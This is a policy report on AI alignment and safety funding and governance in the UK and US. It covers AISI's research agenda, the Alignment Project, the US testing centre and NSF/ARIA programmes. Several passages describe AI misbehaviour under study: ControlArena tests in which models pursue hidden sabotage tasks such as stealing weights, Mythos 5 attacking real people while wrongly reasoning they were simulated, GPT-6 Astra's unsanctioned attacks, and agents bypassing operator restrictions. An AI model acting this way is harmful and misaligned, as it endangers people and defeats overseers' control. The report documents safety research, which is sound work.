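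In 1980, Leonard Adleman, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, learned that the NSA wanted to pay for part of the work he had asked NSF to fund. He objected because he feared that the agency's money would bring restrictions on publishing. Joint funding can worry the researchers it is meant to protect if they think the security partner will set the conditions.

The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought a compromise. A study group of academics and officials recommended in 1981 that cryptographers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented. Under this voluntary system, researchers could ignore the agency's advice, and public research on cryptography continued to grow.

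Similar arguments in other fields led President Reagan to issue National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) in September 1985. It covers federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied work whose results scientists would ordinarily publish. Under the directive, these results should remain unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government should classify the research, preferably before it begins. Classification is a formal decision with known consequences, so it avoids the uncertainty about what researchers may say that an informal warning can create.

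NSDD-189 does not override laws such as those on export controls, which leaves a large gap. By 2005 the National Research Council had found pressure to use export controls to restrict publication and participation in 6.1 research. It warned that research under such controls no longer counted as fundamental under the directive, and recommended letting managers negotiate the restrictions out of university grants. Distribution of JASON's own study of basic research was restricted until 2010, when the Pentagon released it after Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists appealed under freedom of information law.

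AI Forge protects open publication better than open participation. It classes its projects as fundamental research and asks universities to share the results under permissive open-source licences. This partly addresses the LessWrong reader's concern about ownership in AE Studio's DARPA programme. But only US citizens and permanent residents may lead a project, and every foreign participant, including permanent residents, must submit extra paperwork and get approval before the pitch stage. The National Research Council had listed "no restrictions on the nationality of researchers" among the marks of basic research. Such rules may keep out people who would have stayed to work on the problem, since the field has so many foreign students and academics.

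In 2026 the NSA revived its old dispute over cryptography research, this time with companies. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to suspend their cryptography research. HeadTopics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research* describes a narrower aim, that only small teams working closely with the agency should continue. Ollie Whitehouse, the technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed a new and valid discovery but saw no immediate danger.

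The companies replied in a joint statement on 5 December. They said each had found weaknesses in cryptographic protocols, had promptly told the government, and was consulting it on what to disclose and when. They did not announce a pause, and argued that "slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries". The NSA did not immediately respond to questions from the news agency AFP.

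Some delay in publishing is easier to defend here than it was in 1977, because OpenAI and Anthropic had found flaws in protocols that people may still be using and need time to replace. Hellman and his students were publishing methods for protecting messages. A request to stop the research goes further than a delay, since it would also slow the search for other flaws. NSDD-189 gives the companies little help because it protects federally funded research, and they were running their own.

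## What happened to alignment research at the UK AI Security Institute?

Five months after Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI), it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research and invited theorists to apply. The fund grew to £27 million and chose 60 projects. In mid-2026 AISI's chief scientist and several of its alignment researchers left for a new nonprofit, and a second round of grants planned for that summer did not open. In October the government announced another £120 million for AISI, but did not say how much would go to long-run research.

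### The new name

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the new name would reflect AISI's focus on risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. AISI would start a criminal misuse team with the Home Office and work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

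Kyle also said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Some outsiders doubted this. Thian reported in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* that commenters on AISI's LinkedIn page complained that safety covers many issues beyond security, such as transparency and bias.

It was unclear where this left alignment. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists", a phrase that could easily include people who worry about superintelligence. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) sounded more worried in a letter to the chair of the House of Commons science committee. He cited a warning from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, that risks might come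 from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. His statement to Parliament the same day, *AI Security Institute* (2025), repeated the warning and called the institute "critical to this mission". AISI's alignment researchers could now cite a minister when they argued that their work belonged in a security institute.

### What the agenda kept

AISI released *Our Research Agenda* on 6 May 2025. Alignment and control were one of its three priorities, according to the trade body techUK (2025). The agenda lists six areas of risk, including cyber misuse, crime and autonomous systems, and three teams working on solutions. One team tests safeguards against misuse, and the other two work on AI control and alignment respectively.

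The alignment team's first goal was to keep AI systems honest as they develop from human-level ability to superintelligence. It reasoned that a deceptive system could hide evidence of danger, while researchers could use an honest one to help solve the rest of the alignment problem. The team looked for "asymptotic guarantees", proofs that some claim about a system must be true if its training has converged, or settled on a stable result. Such a proof doesn't show that real training will converge, so the team also planned experiments.

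One problem on the agenda comes from debate, a method that Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018. Debate works only if an honest debater can expose a dishonest one's mistakes. But a dishonest debater can quickly produce an argument so convoluted that an honest opponent would need exponential time to refute it. If each extra step in the argument doubled the time needed to find the flaw, 30 extra steps would multiply that time by about a billion.

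Irving, who became AISI's chief scientist, described on the 80,000 Hours podcast how researchers discovered this problem. At OpenAI, he had hired Beth Barnes, who ran debates between people about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. Debaters could win by making a complicated argument that sounded true but had a flaw neither side could find. Barnes found and fixed other weaknesses in the method but could not fix this one. In August 2026, Irving said there was still no good solution.

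The control team's work was more practical, although the team also aimed to keep up with superintelligence. The team built ControlArena, a set of test environments that imitate the code and infrastructure inside AI companies. Researchers give an AI system a legitimate task and a hidden one, such as stealing a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and check whether the safeguards catch the hidden task.

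This agenda was much broader than the Center for AI Policy had feared when it described the renamed institute as covering harms with a clear perpetrator. For example, it included the danger that many AI agents interacting could make markets unstable, which can happen without a criminal or foreign enemy. But AISI called the agenda a snapshot of its current priorities, so it was not a commitment to keep funding them. The agenda also left out AISI's research on AI systems that can help with dangerous science, and AISI said it could not publish all its methods and objectives because its work was sensitive.

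### The Alignment Project

AISI launched the Alignment Project on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million. Its backers included Canada's AI safety institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, and two British public funders, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and Amazon offered up to £5 million of computing credits.

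The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* gave the same mix of security and economic reasons that ministers used later. In it, Kyle linked alignment to "safeguarding our national security".

The call for proposals also used the language of security. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asked how to stop AI systems from taking "actions that pose risks to our collective security", even if they try to, and how to design systems that would not try. AISI then broke these questions down by academic discipline, including computational complexity theory, economics, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. A complexity theorist could therefore apply with a question from their own field, without explaining how the military or police might use the answer.

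In February 2026 AISI announced another £12 million, bringing the total to £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money and about a fifth of the total. In *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, OpenAI said it wanted to support research that would still matter if today's dominant methods failed on more capable systems.

The AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute shortlisted 101 applicants and helped them improve their plans and budgets. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals and chose 60, so about one in 13 applications succeeded. The average grant would be about £450,000 if the projects received the whole £27 million.

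AISI judged the first proposals partly on "actionability", a criterion that might have favoured work with quick results. But the three projects AISI chose as examples all have distant goals:

- LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. Bengio also sits on the fund's advisory board.
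- The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are studying how rules and incentives could help to control AI systems. One of their subjects is memory, because a designer can make an AI system forget things deliberately, which is not possible with people.
- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's numbers during training. It is hard to predict which solution today's optimisers will settle on. The new one follows a known probability distribution, which might let researchers steer training away from misaligned solutions.

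The Alignment Project is evidence against the claim that a security justification necessarily narrows research, because AISI funded this work after its change of name. In March 2026, the government cited the project and research on whether models could evade human control in its reply to a question about national security, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But the fund's other justifications and backers may also have helped to protect theoretical work, and their influence is hard to separate from that of the security argument.

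AISI also announced its grants quickly. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the launch came a week after the White House called for similar funding. AISI announced the grants less than seven months later, while the American programme, AI Forge, still showed no awards after sixteen months.

### The second round

When AISI announced the first grants, it said applications for the next round would open in summer 2026. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, then its parent department, said the same. By August, however, AISI's web page *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The page gave no reason and did not rule out a second round in 2027.

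It is unclear whether the other grants would suit theorists. SC Media UK's *Government Offers AI Development Research Fund* reports that AISI had previously run a £5 million Challenge Fund, which offered up to £200,000 per project for research on AI security and safety. Its topics included human oversight of autonomous systems. A theorist could do useful work with £200,000, but the Alignment Project offered up to five times as much.

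Some observers think AISI should not become a research funder at all. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argue in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI should not overstretch its technical staff, who are its most important asset. The concern is reasonable because the Alignment Project offered grant holders continuing support from AISI's alignment team as well as money, so every grant took some time from the team's own research.

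Cavanaugh and Camilleri still want AISI to do research, and suggest that it work with ARIA on large projects such as ways to identify AI agents and trace their actions. That work would be useful for security, but it is a different subject from the theory of honest superintelligence.

### Irving's departure and Resolution

Irving announced in May 2026 that he would leave AISI. In *Reflections on AISI*, a post on his website, he said he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons and would start an alignment nonprofit there. He called AISI his "favourite job to date", offered to help find his successor and planned to stay on as an adviser. He also thought that government friction at AISI had decreased in many ways.

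Irving had come to see more value in independent research. When he left Google DeepMind for the government, he assumed that most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, because they had the best models. He later called this "a bad take". Some research does need deep access to the newest models, but he thought companies overlooked many other approaches.

In June, Irving and other researchers announced the nonprofit, first as Sequent and later as Resolution. The founders included Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau from AISI's alignment team, and more of their colleagues were to follow. Holness-Tofts had led strategy and operations for the Alignment Project, according to MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*. The other founders came from Timaeus, a nonprofit that uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematics, to study how neural networks learn and generalise.

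In their announcement, the founders compare Resolution with AI companies and small nonprofits and make no complaint about AISI, so the announcement doesn't support reading these departures as criticism of the institute. One reason they give for staying outside the companies is that researchers who discover that alignment is harder than expected can say so more loudly from outside.

According to the announcement, AISI's work with Timaeus was also one of the main reasons the two groups joined forces. Researchers might use Timaeus's mathematics to find which parts of training affect a model's behaviour, and AISI's research on supervising models to work out how to adjust those parts. So an institute funded on security grounds helped create the partnership that the nonprofit grew out of.

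Irving's departure was a loss for AISI but not necessarily for the field, because it probably gave him more time for alignment. By his own estimate, he was spending about 20% of his time on alignment by the end of his time there, and the rest on advising teams across the institute.

### What remained at AISI

Other senior people changed jobs. In August the interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a longstanding government adviser on AI, became director. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) also reports that the government had by then scrapped AISI's original parent department. In September the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, announced that she would step back because of personal circumstances and become vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security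 Institute* (2026).

The AI Security Institute (AISI) still had an alignment team in October 2026. Its job board listed eight openings, including one in alignment, one in the alignment red team, which tests how well-aligned models are, and a general invitation to prospective research directors. The alignment vacancy was for someone to lead work on "Agentic AI Risk Modelling and Mitigations". A year earlier, AISI had advertised for an alignment research manager, promising "foundational research" and "huge amounts of autonomy". The difference may indicate a move towards the risks of current AI agents, but two job advertisements are weak evidence, and the new leader might still choose foundational questions.

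The red team looks for tendencies in models that could lead to a loss of human control. AISI published research of this kind in October, after its test agents had acted against real people. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* describes how researchers gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 model a summary of its actions so far, then either let it continue or asked whether the next step would be harmful. In some versions, they told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and it attacked just as often. It could agree that an attack would be harmful and still carry it out.

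The model also erred in only one direction. It wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never gave an incorrect justification that implied a target was real. AISI called this "motivated reasoning". The finding is immediately useful to anyone who runs AI agents, and it matters for long-run research because many plans for supervising future systems depend on models giving honest reasons for what they do.

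AISI clearly continued to study misalignment, but it is uncertain whether the institute still had enough theorists to work on problems that are not urgent for any current model, such as convoluted arguments in debate.

### Another £120 million

AISI was already well funded. Mint's *AI oversight* reports that it received £240 million from the government in 2025 and had an annual budget of about £66 million. The American centre for testing AI models got $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

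On 24 October 2026, four days before the budget, the government announced an additional £120 million for AISI, nearly two years' funding at the previous rate. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) said the money would support AISI's "testing and research", including tests of new AI systems and the development of technical standards. It did not mention alignment, divide the money between testing and long-run research, or say how many years it would cover.

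Most of the rest of the package addressed immediate threats. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026) reported more than £415 million for AI security, including £165 million for defence against biological threats and £60 million for cyber defence. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026), the budget also created a £40 million unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents and described national security as any government's first duty.

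The timing also suggests officials were thinking about urgent dangers. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* also mentions an OpenAI model that hacked an Australian government health website.

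Even so, AISI could easily afford more alignment grants. A second round as large as the first would take less than a quarter of the extra £120 million, even without contributions from companies or charities. If there is no second round, lack of money is unlikely to be the main reason.

There is also a practical case for spending more on theory, because a foreign government can interrupt model testing more easily than mathematical work on debate. AISI cannot force companies to let it test their models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that in September 2026 the White House asked leading AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI got its access back after 17 days.

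### The five tests

| Test | Alignment research at AISI, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duration | Unknown: concern about AI was still growing |
| Direction | Yes until mid-2026; unclear since |
| Openness | Mostly: AISI published its alignment agenda and announced its grants, but withheld some sensitive work |
| People | Yes for Irving, Holness-Tofts and Pfau, who stayed in alignment; unknown for the rest of the team |
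| Succession | Partly: Resolution hired some of the staff, but no new sponsor had announced a successor to the grants |

The staff who left had a well-known leader, an existing partnership with Timaeus and $160 million in funding at launch, which put them in a much better position than the young theoretical physicists who lost military support around 1970. The 60 grant holders are more like those physicists, because each group will have to find its own money when its grant ends. UK Research and Innovation and ARIA would be natural sponsors, since both are civilian funders that already support the Alignment Project. Resolution's founders have said only that they may explore making grants to other groups.

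## What happened to the US centre for testing AI models?

The US government's centre for testing AI models has had three names since 2023. In June 2026 the Trump administration told it to stop publishing its assessments of models, although a few still appeared. By November it had an appropriation of $10 million a year and no permanent director, and its officials were reportedly answering informally to the White House. There is very little public evidence of long-run safety research at the centre.

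### Three names

The centre began in 2023, under President Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to NIST, the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and standards. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it. In late 2024 it and its British counterpart jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before their release, according to UK AISI. It also drafted guidelines on preventing misuse.

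In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said they would no longer limit innovators. Yet most of the centre's new duties concerned security. It was to test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", compare American AI systems with those of adversaries, and look for backdoors in foreign ones. It was also to oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology.

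The list did not include alignment. The word "demonstrable" is also a problem for long-run research, because nobody can yet demonstrate a risk from a system that hasn't been built.

As CAISI, the centre published several studies of Chinese models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, for example, found that Moonshot AI's model was China's most capable when it came out in November 2025, but still behind the leading American ones. The centre also worked on testing methods. It asked for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks, described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and wrote about AI agents that cheat on their tests. Of the centre's known work, this is the closest to long-run research, because better testing methods may stay useful long after any particular model is obsolete.

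President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and that autumn CAISI adopted his term and became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are almost word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The new name is therefore little evidence of a new interest in systems far more capable than people, which is what alignment researchers mean by superintelligence.

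### How much money does it have?

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. The centre also had a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026. The appropriation plus half of the loan comes to about $15 million, the fiscal 2026 total used by the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

A larger figure, $55 million, comes from a letter to Congress that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups signed. That figure covers all AI research and measurement at NIST, including the centre's $10 million.

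| Amount | What it is |
|---|---|
| $10 million | The centre's appropriation for fiscal 2026 |
| About $5 million a year | The loan, in fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| $55 million | NIST's appropriation for all its AI work in fiscal 2026 |
| $27 million | The president's request for the centre for fiscal 2027 |
| $20 million a year | What a House bill would authorise for fiscal 2027 to 2032 |
| $84 million a year | The Institute for Progress's estimate of what the centre needs |

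The loan also explains why comparisons with Britain's AISI differ. In July 2026, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put AISI's funding at almost six times the centre's $15 million. In November, the Associated Press put it at eight times the centre's funding, counting only the $10 million appropriation. Both comparisons imply an AISI budget of $80 million to $90 million.

The November figure may also be more current. The loan was for fiscal 2025 and 2026, and fiscal 2026 ended on 30 September. Unless some of the loan was left over, the centre's resources fell by a third in the autumn, while public concern about AI was growing.

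The $84 million estimate covers everything the White House's AI Action Plan assigned to the centre to prepare the government for advanced AI. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, and running tests and monitoring AI progress $13.7 million. Sharing findings and working with industry and other countries would cost $10.2 million, and bringing experts into government $3.5 million. The remaining $32 million or so would pay for support staff, computing, contracts and overheads. The Institute for Progress based these figures on conversations with testing organisations and staffing at similar institutes. It campaigns for a larger budget for the centre, so it has a reason to make the tasks look expensive.

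The think tank's cheaper plan is more relevant to long-run research. It estimated that a minimal version of the centre would cost $26 million, and judged that this version could not spare anyone to work with DARPA. So even if Congress granted the president's full request of $27 million, the centre might have no staff to contribute to AI Forge, the DARPA programme it was supposed to help with.

### The executive order of 2 June 2026

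In spring 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model showed that AI could carry out serious cyberattacks, and security officials sought more control over testing. On 5 May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would give the centre new models to test before release. Within a week the announcement had disappeared from the department's website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). The Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported that White House officials had told the centre to remove it while they finished an executive order.

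Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. It requires the treasury secretary, the director of the NSA and the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to create a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. They also decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers.

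Companies take part voluntarily. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the order calls for a framework that lets them give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order does not authorise the government to require licences for new models.

The centre formally kept its role, because its duties cover unclassified tests. But some administration officials complained that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing. The dispute resembles the earlier one between Stephen Walker and the NSA over who should run a computer security centre. This time the Commerce Department kept its centre, but the NSA gained control over who could see the classified results.

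The testing rules have stayed secret too. The White House finished the voluntary framework in August but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that in November the administration declined to give the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project key documents about the framework, despite an agreement that followed a freedom of information lawsuit. So researchers outside government cannot check whether the tests measure the right things.

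### The halt, and what still came out

A week after Trump signed the order, news emerged that officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, had told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. The centre continued to test models internally.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy (Senator Budd's office, 2026). Budd supported the NSA's involvement in testing but wanted the centre to work alongside it and publish its research "to the extent possible", arguing that open findings help other researchers and companies. He also treated competition with China as a reason to publish, and praised the centre for comparing Chinese models with American ones and for warning businesses about security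 flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Some assessments still appeared after the halt. On 17 July the centre released NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on a Chinese model that anyone could download. It found that the model was roughly as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, and would help develop cyberattacks. Later that month, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that American and British testers had found Moonshot's newest model to be behind the leading closed American models in hacking ability.

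British involvement might explain why the Kimi K3 report came out, since AISI could have published its own findings anyway, but it can't explain the GLM-5.2 report, which the centre produced alone. Most likely, either the halt applied mainly to American models, or officials reviewed reports one at a time and approved these two. Both reports covered Chinese models, so they revealed no American company's secrets, and the Kimi K3 findings reflected well on the United States. If so, the administration chose which results to publish partly based on whose models they covered.

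In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped. By November the centre had stopped publishing most model assessments but not all of its work, although the Associated Press reported that month that it had stopped publishing its research. In October the centre, the NSA and CISA issued NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). By December, according to NIST, the centre was seeking comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using AI.

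The October guidance shows that security agencies can take an interest in misalignment. It covers incidents in which AI agents bypass their operators' restrictions when neither the operator nor an attacker told them to. NIST plans further guidance on such incidents and a working group on monitoring and containing agents, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. These precautions are useful for catching and stopping misbehaviour by existing agents, but finding out why training produces it, or how to prevent it in more capable systems, is a separate research problem.

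AISI, meanwhile, continued to publish findings about American models. In September, it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

### Directors and the White House

The centre had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, took the job, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic. Chris Fall took over but resigned within months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

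Even with a director, the centre had little influence on major decisions. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models that summer, Fall reportedly received a briefing on their capabilities, and the centre seems to have run tests a few days earlier. But Transformer describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, in which the test results seem to have had little effect.

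In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Lutnick had reportedly invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre about six months earlier. In November two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

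Critics of the arrangement fear that politics could influence decisions on subjects such as cybersecurity and biological weapons, and that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings to please the AI industry. Others think being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

The critics have the stronger evidence so far, because White House officials had already removed a director and stopped most of the reports. The hopeful view is still reasonable, since the centre had been easy to ignore inside the Commerce Department and so had little influence to lose. But more money would still depend on Congress, and even a prominent, well-funded centre might do little long-run research if its senior staff spent their time advising the White House on the latest models.

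### Would a law protect it?

Lutnick could rewrite the centre's duties in a press statement because Congress had never set them out in law. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), from Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, has come closer than any other bill to defining them in law. It would rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and give its director a place in White House discussions of AI policy.

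Most of the duties in the bill concern testing and security. The director would also support voluntary standards on reliability, including interpretability, and a research programme on measuring what AI systems can and cannot do. An interested director could use these provisions to fund some longer-term work. But the bill would allow the director to publish assessments without requiring it, so publication could stop again. The centre's legal basis would expire after five years.

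The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorise $20 million a year. Obernolte called that insufficient and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, favoured a higher figure but did not want to endanger the bill's progress. According to Transformer, House rules prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Even that amount would need a separate appropriation, and the National Science Foundation's funding after the CHIPS and Science Act shows how far appropriations can differ from authorised amounts.

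As far as public reports show, the full House had not voted on the bill by early December. Bills lapse if they have not passed when a Congress ends in early January, and their sponsors must then reintroduce them.

Two other proposals would give the centre very different roles. One, the draft Great American AI Act by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and let it license private auditors of AI models. It would also override many state AI laws, a provision most Democrats opposed. Its sponsors had not introduced the bill by July.

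Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. It would instead make the NSA the main reviewer. Developers would have to give the NSA access to powerful models before release and generally follow its recommendations. The bill went to two House committees. If it became law, the case for funding a separate civilian centre to test for the same dangers would be weaker, unless the centre did research that the NSA did not.

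### What is known about long-run research there

The best evidence that the centre could do such research is that Paul Christiano was its head of AI safety in July 2026. He once led alignment work at OpenAI and co-wrote the 2018 paper on debate. Transformer's sources said that the centre was continuing its research as well as its tests, but they did not describe the research, which may include unpublished alignment work. Since June 2025, however, alignment has not appeared in the centre's listed duties, and the centre has announced nothing like the agenda or the grants that AISI produced.

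| Test | The American centre, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duration | Unknown: concern about AI was still growing, and the temporary loan covered only fiscal 2025 and 2026 |
| Direction | Unknown: there is no public long-run agenda to compare its work with |
| Openness | Partly: guidance and two reports on Chinese models appeared after the June halt, but most assessments stopped |
| People | Partly: two directors left in 2026, but Christiano was still there in July |
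| Succession | Unknown: the NSA gained a role in testing, but no sponsor had offered to take over any long-run research |

AISI had a similar security justification and still paid for theorists, so the justification alone cannot explain this record. The American centre had much less money, and its leadership became caught up in disputes between the White House, the Commerce Department and Anthropic. But the security justification made the halt easier to defend. Officials who believe a test result could help an enemy have a reason to withhold it, and outsiders who have not seen the result cannot easily show that the officials are wrong.

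## Does AI safety funding last longer when security is not the reason?

AI safety funding has not clearly lasted longer when its sponsors gave reasons other than security. Two of the shortest commitments came from a philanthropic fund and an AI company. An American civilian science programme closed after two rounds of grants, and a British one moved towards cybersecurity. Some of the largest commitments date only from 2026, so nobody knows yet how long they will last.

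### The National Science Foundation

In February 2023 NSF announced a programme on "learning-enabled" systems, which have parts that learn from data, and planned to spend $20 million on it over two fiscal years. Its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), justified the programme by the spread of AI into high-stakes settings such as healthcare, criminal justice and finance.

NSF required applicants to define safety precisely and explain how they would use proof or rigorous experiments to show that a system met the definition. It also wanted new ways to inspect a model's internal logic. Its examples of unsafe behaviour included "competently achieving unintended objectives", which is close to misalignment. NSF excluded research on protecting systems against adversaries.

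Open Philanthropy, a funder of work on risks from advanced AI, contributed $5 million, a quarter of the planned total. The first awards totaled $10.9 million for 11 projects, according to NSF. Many of the projects dealt with robots, self-driving cars or power grids, but a Harvard team proposed to study the theory of generative AI safety in the near and long term.

NSF had planned only two rounds and has since archived the call. Some grants could last four years, so a project from the second round could run until 2028. According to the Siebel School's *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, two grant holders at the University of Illinois called the safety of language models a long-term topic and planned to ask NSF for more money. Grant holders also met other safety researchers in February 2025, and *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Durrett and colleagues, 2025)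 set out a new agenda for theory, methods and tools.

NSF's next large effort on these subjects was AI Forge, a joint programme with DARPA that NSF presents as a source of breakthroughs "for national security". AI Forge still includes interpretability, and one of its three main subjects is resistance to adversaries, which the 2023 programme excluded.

The same agency has therefore funded similar research with and without a security justification. The earlier grants lasted up to three or four years, while AI Forge projects last a year at most. This fits the critics' view that security sponsors are impatient. But DARPA favours short projects in general, and AI was advancing faster in 2026 than in 2023, so the security justification may not be why the AI Forge projects are shorter.

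NSF's civilian mission has not given it a secure budget either. In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that overall federal funding for scientific research would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). The $5 billion in the headline would come from NSF, NASA and other agencies, and would pay for using AI in science rather than for making AI safe.

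Congress may limit the fall in NSF funding. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $8.8 billion for NSF, slightly more than in 2026, while House appropriators backed a 20% cut, according to McKenzie (2026), in *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed*. The Senate committee's reasons include keeping the United States at the forefront of AI and quantum science, so even this civilian budget is partly justified by international competition.

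An appropriation also does not guarantee that researchers will get the money. UA.News' *Lofgren questions NSF over $1.4 billion for research* cites a New York Times report that NSF had not distributed $1.4 billion from Congress, about a fifth of its research budget for fiscal 2026. An NSF spokesperson said the foundation had moved the money to priorities that fit the administration's wider initiatives.

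### ARIA changes course

ARIA, one of the British public funders behind the Alignment Project, began its Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 and plans to end it in late 2027. The budget is £59 million, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The original plan was to build a "gatekeeper" for powerful AI. Suppose an AI system proposes a way to run an electricity grid. Using a mathematical model of the grid and a precise limit on acceptable risk, the gatekeeper would approve the proposal only with a proof that it stayed within the limit. Operators would have to trust the model, the limit and the proof checker, but not the AI system. ARIA hoped to show that this could bring economic benefits and to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only in this way.

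In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the part of the programme that would have developed the machine learning for this, worth £18 million, almost a third of the budget. It had already offered several teams three and a half months of funding to write full proposals. The programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that AI companies were advancing so fast that he expected them to develop most of the necessary abilities anyway, and that he would probably choose none of the applicants. When he mentioned this to ARIA's chief technology officer, the officer suggested stopping immediately.

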